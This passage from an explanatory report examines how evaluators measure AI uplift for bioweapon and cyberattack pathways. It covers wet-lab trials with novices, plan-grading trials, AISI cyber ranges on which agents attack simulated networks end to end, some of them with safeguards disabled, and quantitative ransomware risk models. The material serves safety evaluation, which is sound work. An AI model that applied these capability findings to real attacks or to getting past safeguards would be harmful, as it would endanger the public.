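A reader can reconstruct these overlaps only because one task was a prerequisite for another. Researchers who run such trials should publish how many people passed each combination of tasks. These counts take a few lines to report, and other evaluators can use them to calculate the conditional rates they need.

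### Further along, but seldom finished

Hong and colleagues also divided the three core tasks and the RNA task into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at all of them except the last step of cloning.

The 22 comparisons are weaker evidence of uplift than they appear because they are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts at the first four, so a group in which more people start a task tends to stay ahead for several steps. A statistical model that accounts for this gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. That is moderate evidence, and the model assumes that AI has the same proportional effect at every step within a task.

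The results for cloning do not fit that assumption well. Twenty-two people with AI reached the milestone, which was partial success with some errors allowed, and 12 of them (55%) met the final standard. Without AI, 18 people reached the milestone and 14 of them (78%) met the final standard. The numbers are small again, but they would fit an assistant that gets people started quickly and then fails to help them get every detail right.

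Virus production had a different problem, because its milestone and final test did not measure the same thing. Ten people in each group met the milestone, but 14 in the AI group passed the final test, so at least four of them passed without meeting the milestone. A milestone that people can skip and still succeed is a poor measure of progress. An evaluator can catch this in a pilot by checking that everyone who passes the final test has also met every milestone.

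The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and its successful participants typically needed three attempts, compared with four for those in the other group. Because participants could retry for weeks, the final count of successes doesn't capture all of this benefit. An attacker who had less time, or who risked discovery with each failure, would gain more from AI than the ratio of 1.25 suggests.

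To get more from the sparse data, Hong and colleagues fitted a model that combines all five tasks and allows for differences in participants' skill. It estimates that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The earlier interval for the core sequence has the same upper limit but measures something different. For the core sequence, the same model estimates a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, rather than the 2.9 obtained by cubing 1.42 for three tasks.

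The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it assumes the five tasks are similar enough that results on one help estimate the effect on the others. It is still the best single summary of the trial. A modest benefit is more likely than none, and a large benefit is unlikely for these users and models.

### Good answers that novices could not use

These results are much weaker than those on computer-based tasks, where Zhang and colleagues found a large uplift with models from the same period. The chat records from Active Site's trial suggest some reasons. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for procedural work such as cell culture, but cloning required the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend specific materials, and they often got both wrong. The AI group requested its first materials sooner than the internet group but requested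 the correct ones at about the same rate.

Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Novices would often discover such errors only when the experiment failed, and would then have to work out why.

The AI group may also have used the models badly. Forty percent never uploaded a picture, although the models could have examined photographs of cells or equipment. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills people learn by watching. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more confident that AI would have helped.

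Participants who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures to it, did no better at cell culture than those who did so less. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between AI use and success. But people who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. Only a trial that randomly assigned different amounts of training or access could show whether more AI use helps.

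### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast of 12% completion without AI and 27% with it. The medians were 8% without AI and 16% with it among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and 30% and 40% among virologists.

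The forecast of 27% with AI was clearly too high, since four successes in 77 suggest a true rate of at most about 13%. The forecast that AI would roughly double completion could still be right, because a ratio of 2.25 (27% divided by 12%) lies inside the trial's confidence interval. Virologists were the furthest off on the rates with and without AI, yet the ratio of their two medians, 1.33, almost matches the pooled model's estimate for the core sequence. They seem to have misjudged how hard the work is for novices more than how much AI would help.

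Forecasters also gave a median 0.3% chance that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028, either by accident or deliberately. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, they would raise this to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore roughly double their estimate of the risk. The smaller increase is reasonable because novices account for only part of the risk and a novice attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

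Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The group expected that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat, so the forecasts are untested.

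### Only partly end-to-end

Active Site's trial followed the same people through several tasks, but Hong and colleagues stress that it did not test whether participants could join the tasks into a single workflow. Participants could work on several tasks in parallel, and the researchers supplied the DNA for virus production, so a hidden flaw in a participant's cloning could not ruin that later task. The trial also left out setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials, and it simplified the cloning.

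For these reasons, the completion rates of 5% to 7% probably overstate how many of these novices could have built even the harmless virus from start to finish in eight weeks. More time would help them. Respondents in the forecasting study thought that success on the core tasks would be strongly associated with completing a full workflow over several months, but nobody has tested this judgment.

Testing tasks separately also gives AI little chance to help or mislead people across steps, so the trial could have underestimated or overestimated uplift.

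The researchers made the tasks biologically unrelated largely for safety, so that no participant would learn or produce a connected sequence. To test a whole pathway, an evaluator has to find one that is harmless at every step but still resembles the dangerous one. The closer the resemblance, the more participants learn that they could misuse.

The 11.8% and 18.2% success rates also depend partly on where the researchers set the pass mark. The standard for virus production proved too strict for the small amounts of material that participants received, so the researchers lowered it to a fifth of its original level. They did this before learning who was in which group, so they could not use the change to favour either one.

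### A short pathway with ten people

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, did make participants use their own results from each step in the next. Ten employees without laboratory experience spent three days trying to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Anyone who failed could start again once.

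| Outcome | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Finished, and a later test found the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The ratio is 3 on the first attempt, 1.3 after two attempts and 1.5 after the final test. With five people in each group, none of these differences is distinguishable from chance. The table is more useful for showing what a test of separate steps can miss. A second attempt narrowed the gap between the groups, and one person in each group passed every daily check without making the product. A trial that stopped at the daily checks would have counted both as successes.

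Most failures on the first attempt came on the second day. Four people in the internet group reached that day and one passed it. In the AI group, five reached it and three passed. Everyone who reached the third day passed it. Even in a trial this small, the results for each day pointed to the second day as a likely bottleneck, which a single completion rate would not have shown.

Staff gave advice to people who were stuck, so the completion rates do not measure what participants could have done alone. In an earlier version of the study, volunteers used a model that took audio and video input, and they repeatedly received instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. They also found the constant audio and video distracting. The final version used text, although some participants complained that the long answers slowed the work down.

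The Los Alamos researchers conclude that studies like theirs should describe how people use AI and give up on statistical significance. Their observations support the first recommendation. The red button is a useful finding that a significance test would not have revealed, and it suggests a possible safeguard, since a model could refuse to give instructions for operating particular equipment. But a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release also needs to know how large the model's effect is, and a study of ten people is too small to measure that, even with close observation.

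They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a task that most of the control group completes leaves little room for uplift. But in Active Site's trial, almost nobody in either group completed the core sequence, so a moderate effect could not show up in the completion rate. A very hard task can reveal a very large change, such as a rise from 1% to 30%. To detect a 1.5-fold or twofold increase, an evaluator needs a task that a fair share of people complete without AI.

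### Grading a plan for the whole pathway

Trials that grade written plans for the whole pathway are much quicker than laboratory work, and they can include steps that no one could safely perform. They also show whether AI helps people choose an approach and make the steps fit together.

RAND published an influential early trial of this kind, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Its 36 participants, who included experts, students and novices, planned attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. Plans written with one model scored slightly lower than those written without AI, and plans written with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The trial used public versions of the models, which often refused to answer, so it measured what people could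 get from them with safeguards in place. Both were early models, and the results have no bearing on current ones.

Anthropic's trials show larger effects with later models. In early 2025 the company reported that its models gave novices some help with planning, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Later that year, its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the published safety report on the model) described a trial in which biologists with doctorates planned how to reconstruct a virus. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet.

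The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial with 33 biologists trained to doctoral level. Plans written with AI earned 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for plans written with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference. Graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

The score ratio in that trial is 1.7. No plan in either group was fully viable, so there is no ratio to calculate for the share of viable plans. The scores are evidence that AI gave these experts substantial help with planning, while the absence of a viable plan suggests that something still prevented them from succeeding. That absence is only limited reassurance because the sample is small. Even if all 33 experts had used AI and none had produced a viable plan, the true share of viable plans could be as high as about 11%.

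### From a plan to a result

A plan that earns nine-tenths of the marks can still fail because of one mistake. But a person who starts with a flawed plan may find the flaw and correct it. Participants in Active Site's trial started with no plan, and some succeeded after several failures.

Even a perfect measure of plan quality would overstate uplift if hands-on skill were the main barrier. In a hypothetical group, 15% of people with a sound plan complete the laboratory work, compared with 5% of those with an unsound one. If AI raises the share of sound plans from 20% to 60% and gives no other help, completion rises from 7% to 11%. The uplift ratio is 3 for planning and about 1.6 for the whole pathway.

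Nobody has published measured values for the 15% and the 5%. An evaluator could measure them by having people write plans for a harmless project, asking experts to grade the plans, and then having the same people attempt the project. If people with high-scoring plans finished far more often than people with low-scoring plans, developers could use plan scores as a cheap warning between laboratory trials. If they finished only slightly more often, a large rise in plan scores would be much less alarming.

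Plan trials currently have the clear advantage of including experts. No published laboratory trial appears to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists. Results for novices cannot fill this gap, because experts may benefit from a model long before novices do. An evaluator who waits for novices to succeed may therefore notice the risk late. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate training in biology.

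### Designing the next trial

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to a 2026 post for the evaluation organization METR by Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Developers usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they cannot run a trial like this for each model.

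METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do. Most of the cost is fixed, so each trial could compare several models. The proposal works only if a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after release. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot take it back if a trial finds a problem six months later.

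Each trial could be more informative if participants continued with their own results wherever possible and received prepared material only after failing a step. Researchers could then measure the completion rate for the whole pathway and the success rate for every step in a single group of people. The Los Alamos team recommends dividing the work so that people can continue after a failure, although in its pilot those who failed had to start again.

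Training should include practice using AI for laboratory work. After four hours of general advice, many participants still didn't know they could photograph their cells and ask the AI what was wrong. An attacker with months to prepare would probably learn this. Researchers could add a group that practises using AI on a similar laboratory task before the trial starts. Comparing this group with the ordinary AI group would show how much of the modest result was due to the users' lack of practice and how much to the models' limits.

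The baseline could be more realistic too. Active Site let participants read online forums but not post questions, and it blocked email and messaging. A real novice could ask strangers for help under some pretext. If both groups could do this, the trial would still isolate the effect of AI, but it would be harder to supervise, and the researchers would have to stop outsiders from passing on a chatbot's answers.

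Trials with experts need a different structure because experts, who range from recent graduates to laboratory heads, differ from one another far more than beginners do. Each expert could work both with and without AI, as some novices did in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, on matched tasks in random order. Matching the tasks is difficult, and experts are expensive and hard to recruit. Defining success is even harder when the task is to design something new, because there is no established result to compare it with. Righetti expects such studies to be substantially harder than the trial with novices and argues that researchers should start piloting them now.

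## Measuring the whole pathway on cyber ranges

Active Site's trial took more than a year, and its participants still never joined their tasks into a single workflow. Evaluators in cybersecurity can test a whole attack much more cheaply. They build a cyber range, a simulated network with no connection to real systems, and let an AI agent attack it from the first step to the last. Afterwards they reset the network and start again. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has published the longest series of such tests. A full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

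### How a range test runs

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. Experts planted weaknesses in it and arranged them into a chain of 32 steps, from studying the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the chain. Folkerts and colleagues describe the range in a 2026 paper.

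Every run begins from the same foothold inside the network. The agent receives a goal, then repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. A program records which of the 32 steps the agent has completed. As in any end-to-end test, the agent must continue from its own results. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, explain that the agent learns whether it has finished the task but gets no signal about partial progress.

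A run ends when the agent finishes or uses up its token budget. Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and AISI allows up to 100 million per run. The count includes everything the model rereads before each action, so the limit is tighter than it sounds. The agent makes different choices on each run, so AISI usually does ten runs for each model.

### What the range leaves out

The Last Ones starts with the agent already inside the network. Nobody monitors the network, no security software intervenes, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. When a model first completed the range, in April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

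Even a small chance of being stopped at each step could greatly reduce an agent's completion rate over 32 steps. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its runs on the passive range. If defenders had a 2% chance of noticing and stopping it at each step, its completion rate would fall to 31% (0.6 × 0.98³²). If that chance were 5%, the rate would fall to 12%. An agent that expected defenders might move more quietly, which would make these drops smaller but probably slow it down.

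Sperisen and colleagues argue that evaluators now need to include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because AI agents have become too capable for simpler settings. They acknowledge that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. To compare models, an evaluator would have to test each one against the same defenders.

Until such ranges exist, a separate test of evasion can partly substitute for them. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% on individual network-attack tasks but only 52% on evasion tasks. A passive range would test the model's network-attack skills but not its ability to evade detection.

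Range tests also measure what an agent can do alone, not what it adds to a person. They supply only the AI-alone condition in the design that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, and AISI's figure of 20 hours for an expert is an estimate, not a result from a control group. A novice would have almost no chance of doing that work unaided, so the agent's completion rate is close to a novice's uplift in percentage points on this part of the pathway, provided the novice can obtain the model, get past its safeguards and point it at a target. Experts could probably complete the range without AI, so most of their gain would be throughput uplift, which a completion rate does not capture.

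### Average steps and completion rate

AISI reports two scores from the same runs: the average number of steps completed, and the number of runs in which the agent completed all 32. If every step were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, the share of runs completing all 32 steps would be the success rate at each step raised to the 32nd power.

| Reliability per step | Average steps completed | Completion rate | Chance of at least one completion in ten runs |
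|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% | 29% |
| 95.1% | 15.5 | 20% | 89% |
| 96.3% | 18.3 | 30% | 97% |
| 98.4% | 24.9 | 60% | over 99% |

An agent that finishes 60% of its runs is only about three percentage points more reliable at each step than one that finishes 20%, but it fails much less often, at about one step in 63 instead of one in 20.

The average number of steps completed is better than the completion rate for comparing weak agents. When per-step reliability rises from 80% to 90%, the average more than doubles, but ten runs would probably still produce no completions. Among strong agents, the completion rate shows differences more clearly, because it triples when reliability rises from 95.1% to 98.4%, while the average rises by only 60%.

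Real steps vary in difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which in this simple model would mean a completion rate of about 22% and a roughly 90% chance of completing at least one of ten runs, but it completed none. That could be bad luck, but a few hard steps that stop most runs would explain it better.

A stall at one of these steps is hard to interpret. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then got stuck. AISI points out that the agent may have lacked the skill for a particular step or been unable to keep a long plan going. An evaluator could test this by starting new runs at that step from a prepared state. If the model then succeeded, the long run leading up to that step was probably the problem.

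Getting stuck early can also hide a model's ability at later steps. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, ends in an attack on industrial control systems. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office network and failed to complete the range, so AISI could not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

A model that succeeds on separate tasks can still fail to complete the whole chain. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's single-skill suite on every attempt, using 2.5 million tokens per attempt, but completed the cyber range The Last Ones in only three of ten runs with 100 million tokens per run.

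### A table that mixes two versions

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues published a table of results on The Last Ones. In it, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both average 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 finished two of ten runs and Mythos Preview finished six. These figures, taken at face value, show that models with the same average progress can differ threefold in how often they finish.

Mythos completed six of its ten runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten, which is possible only if the other four runs went very badly. The ten runs total 220 steps. If each completed run counts as 32 steps, the six completed runs account for 192, leaving 28 for the other four, or an average of seven each. Claude Opus 4.5, a much weaker model, averages 11 in the same table.

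The oddity comes from mixing results for two versions of Mythos Preview. In April, AISI tested an early checkpoint (a version saved during development), which averaged 22 steps and completed three runs in ten. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported six completions in ten for a newer checkpoint. Anterola and colleagues combined the first checkpoint's average with the second's completions, and their note treats the two completion figures as measurements of one model. Others made similar mistakes, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* attributes part of a wider disagreement about the model to scores from different versions.

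The figure of two completions for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's system card, but AISI's May report gives three. The extra completion could come from a different set of attempts or a different version of the model.

| Model | Average steps | Completed runs | 95% interval for the completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
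| GPT-5.5, OpenAI's figure | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, AISI's figure | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Plotted only | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

When the two versions of Mythos Preview are separated and only AISI's figures are used, GPT-5.5 and the early version have the same average and the same number of completions. The newer version's lead on this range is uncertain, because two equally good models would show a gap as large as six completions against three more than a third of the time by chance. Cooling Tower provides better evidence of improvement, since the newer version completed it in three of ten attempts after the early version had failed.

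### What zero completions can show

Anterola and colleagues give completion rates "< 0.05", or below 5%, for several models that never finished. Ten runs cannot support that. A model with a true completion rate of 20% would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The upper end of the exact 95% interval is the rate u at which ten failures would have only a 2.5% chance:

(1 − u)¹⁰ = 0.025

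This gives u = 31%. AISI would need 72 runs without a completion to bring the upper limit below 5%. At $85 each, the runs would cost about $6,100, far less than a laboratory trial.

Some models had even fewer full-length runs than the table shows. The table lists no completions in 15 runs for Claude Opus 4.5 and none in ten for GPT-5.3 Codex, but according to AISI's April report, only five runs of each model went up to 100 million tokens. With no completions in five runs, the interval for the completion rate extends to 52%.

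Every completed run contributes 32 steps, so the completion rate cannot exceed the average number of steps divided by 32. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps, which implies a completion rate of at most about 5% if the average is accurate. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, so the same calculation rules out only rates above 50%.

A single completion proves that the true completion rate is above zero, and Anterola and colleagues propose non-zero completion as a trigger for stronger safeguards. But one completion in ten attempts leaves the rate very uncertain, with an interval from 0.3% to 45%.

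### Larger token budgets

With more tokens, an agent can try more approaches, test its guesses and go back to earlier mistakes. Anterola and colleagues, citing Folkerts and colleagues, say that the probability of success grows by up to 59% when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. However, no model had completed The Last Ones when Folkerts and colleagues wrote their paper, so the gain must have been in the number of steps completed.

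A token budget can sharply change the completion rate, because a run that stops one step short counts as a failure. In late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed a harder AISI range, Zero Energy, in all 12 of its runs. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If AISI had stopped every run at that point, the completion rate would have been about 50% instead of 100%.

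McFadyen and colleagues examined whether progress on The Last Ones levels off before 100 million tokens. They counted a model as still improving if it gained even one step in any run between 50 million and 100 million tokens. By that test, three of the five models were still improving at the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low average and the newer version of Mythos Preview at a high one.

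The Mythos result fits poorly with AISI's May report, in which AISI expected more tokens to bring further gains, especially for recent models. McFadyen and colleagues had only five runs per model, and they caution that a plateau under their set-up does not rule out gains under a different one. For example, the limit could be the software that lets a model use tools and manage its notes.

They recommend that evaluators report performance at several token budgets instead of one. Results at small budgets indicate what attackers with little money could do, and results at large budgets indicate what well-funded attackers could do. A fair comparison between two models also requires the same budget for both. Part of the difference between GPT-4o's 1.7 steps at 10 million tokens and Opus 4.5's 11 steps at 100 million comes from Opus 4.5's larger budget.

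An attacker can also spend money on more runs instead of longer ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model, costs an estimated $1.19 for a full-length run, so an attacker could buy about 71 runs for the price of one with Opus 4.6. But DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, so the extra runs might all stop at the same step. On a real network, each failed run would also risk detection.

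### Warning before the first completion

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, averaged 11 steps. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16, halfway through the attack. Neither model completed a run, so the completion rate did not reflect this progress. It first changed in April 2026, when Mythos Preview finished three runs.

The average could not show when a model would first complete the whole chain. If the second half of the chain had contained a step that no model could do, the average might have stayed near 16 for years. An evaluator could look for such a step by starting runs from a prepared state in the second half, which would make the average more useful for forecasting.

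By July, AISI's chart showed two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, close to completing the entire simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The Last Ones was therefore no longer a good way to tell the strongest models apart.

### A range without a planned route

AISI announced the results for Zero Energy on 1 December 2026. This range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with separate systems for general business, administration and research, and automated security software on its machines. The agent's goal is to gain administrative control of the research systems. Unlike The Last Ones, the range has no attack path planted by its builders.

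AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run with their safeguards disabled, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure problem cut short one more, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. With so few runs, the true success rate could be as low as 74% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72% for GPT-6 Astra.

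The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The two models' completion rates are indistinguishable, so the test would have shown no progress if it had measured only completion. The speed would matter to an attacker, because a faster attack leaves defenders less time to respond.

AISI spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. When a chain is long, a modest improvement in per-step reliability can produce such a jump. In the equal-step model with 32 steps, raising reliability from 90% to 99% increases the completion rate from 3% to 72%.

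The average number of steps completed would be harder to use as a warning on a range without a planned route, because there is no fixed list of steps. Evaluators can instead define milestones by results, such as control of a first machine or of one section of the network, but they would need to allow for agents that bypass a milestone. In Zero Energy, for example, a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they could bypass the outer machines altogether.

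Because of this error, Zero Energy did not test whether the models could get into the network from outside. The models still had no login credentials, so the rest of the attack was far from trivial. AISI can therefore conclude that the models can take over such a network from a favourable position, but not that they can complete every stage of an attack on it.

The range was also easier than many real targets. It had no security team, human or automated, to respond to an attack, and AISI had to switch off one group of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services. However, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity authority, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in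 AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, who warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization.

The same article describes the two OpenAI models as far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may be true, but AISI has not published a Zero Energy result for Mythos Preview, and scores from The Last Ones cannot substitute for one. Results on "hardened" targets are also hard to compare. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", while AISI found that the model could take over a hardened network. Both findings can be correct because the two evaluators used different targets.

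AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and test two starting positions, one outside and one inside. If the same models attempt both, the difference in completion rates will show how much of a barrier the break-in is. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and it notes that a person steering the agent could improve its results. Evaluators could measure this help by running all three of Vaccaro and colleagues' conditions on the range. The group without AI would need considerable skill to complete the range at all, so time taken and milestones reached would probably be more informative than completion rates.

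## Combining step results into an estimate for the whole pathway

Few pathways have a range like The Last Ones, where an agent can attempt a whole attack for $85. For the rest, evaluators have to build the pathway's success rate from evidence about its steps. To estimate harm, they also need the number of attempts and the damage each success does:

harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × damage per success

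*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step procedure for filling in this equation. The evaluator chooses scenarios, breaks each one into quantities that someone can estimate, and estimates them for attackers without AI. The evaluator then picks indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores, and asks experts what each score implies for each quantity. Finally, a simulation combines the answers and their uncertainty.

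### A ransomware attack in numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. The AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine. That count is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help.

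The example the researchers publish in full is about criminal gangs that break into small and medium-sized companies, steal data and encrypt files for ransom. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' activities into 14 categories, and left out categories in which failure would not ruin the attack. They gave two preparatory steps a 100% chance of success because a gang that fails at those never launches an attack, so such failures reduce the number of attempts rather than the chance that an attempt succeeds.

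| Step | Without AI: most likely value (5th to 95th percentile) | With AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% (25–90%) | 66% |
| Execution (running malicious code) | 50% (20–90%) | 61% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | 70% (25–90%) | 76% |
| Discovery (mapping the network) | 85% (70–95%) | Not asked |
| Lateral movement (spreading to other machines) | 65% (50–80%) | 70% |
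| Collection of data | 90% (75–95%) | Not asked |
| Command and control | 90% (80–100%) | Not asked |
| Exfiltration (sending data out) | 85% (70–90%) | Not asked |
| Impact (encrypting files) | 80% (60–90%) | 82% |

The most likely values for the steps without AI multiply to a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. The researchers assume that ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year and that each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the expected losses are about $102 million a year.

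Many of the inputs are informed guesses. The 50% figure for execution, for example, is based on scattered facts about how many companies use each security product. Attackers seldom publish their failures, so nobody has good data on how often a step fails.

The researchers compared their total with outside evidence. Their figures imply about $20 million a year in ransoms for the ten gangs, or roughly $600 million if everyone in the trade earned at the same rate. One published estimate of all ransom payments in 2024 was $813 million. This gives some support to the total but not to the estimates for each step, because half as many attempts with twice the success rate would produce the same total, and the uplift from AI could then be very different.

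### From benchmark scores to step probabilities

Turning a benchmark score into an attacker's probability of success requires judgment. In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this for a single step, in which a criminal group develops and deploys malicious software. They showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, the collection of hacking challenges. The fastest human teams had taken from seven minutes to five and a half hours to solve them. For each task, the experts imagined an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder, and estimated the group's chance of success with the model's help.

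The experts were given a baseline success rate of 25% for one step. They estimated that this would rise to 30% to 35% with the models of the time and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If the other steps stayed the same, the whole pathway's success rate would rise by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 with the models of the time and 1.6 to 2.6 with the more capable model.

Those ranges come from very few experts. Seven answered every question, spending about 15 minutes on each task, and the researchers excluded two participants who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The remaining experts still disagreed widely. Giving them the baseline may also have pulled their answers towards 25%.

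Nine of the 43 experts invited to the ransomware study took part. Each made 50 estimates, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between those two. They discussed their reasons in a workshop and then revised their numbers. To save effort, the study did not collect estimates for steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time, which is why the table has gaps.

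The experts needed a benchmark for each quantity, and some of the benchmarks were a poor match. The researchers linked the chance of extracting a ransom to Cybench because some of its tasks involve cryptography, but they admitted that it was not ideal for judging negotiations. An expert reasoning from such a score can rely on little beyond a general impression of the AI's capability.

Human experts gave estimates only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to act as five experts with different professional backgrounds. As a check, they also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario (last column of the table). The simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total harm they implied was in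 some cases less than a tenth of the humans'.

Even the small errors in probability matter when they are all in the same direction, since five estimates that are each 6% too low make the product 27% too low. The human estimates are also imperfect. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

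Both studies assume that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities. To account for safeguards, an evaluator needs to weight the success rates with and without AI by the share of attackers who do and don't get past the safeguards. If a step succeeds 25% of the time without AI and 40% with it, and half the attackers gain access, the success rate is 32.5% (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 25%). Multiplying 40% by one half gives 20%, which is too low because it assumes that attackers stopped by the safeguards have no chance of succeeding without AI.

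### Carrying the uncertainty through

Multiplying the lowest values in the ransomware table gives a 0.1% chance of success without AI, and multiplying the highest gives 43%. That range is too wide because the steps are unlikely to all be at their worst, or all at their best, at the same time. To get a better estimate, the researchers ran a simulation. They fitted probability distributions to each expert's answers. Then they picked an expert at random, drew one value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values, repeating this process 100,000 times.

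Using one expert's answers for a whole draw preserves the correlation between errors at different steps. An expert who overrates attackers at one step may well overrate them at others. If a draw mixed several experts' answers, these errors would tend to cancel out, making the result look too certain.

The researchers arranged the quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others. The step probabilities, number of attackers, number of attempts and damage all depend on the benchmark scores, so raising a score shifts them together. The network captures only the part of the correlation between steps that comes from the AI, and leaves out differences in the attackers' own skill.

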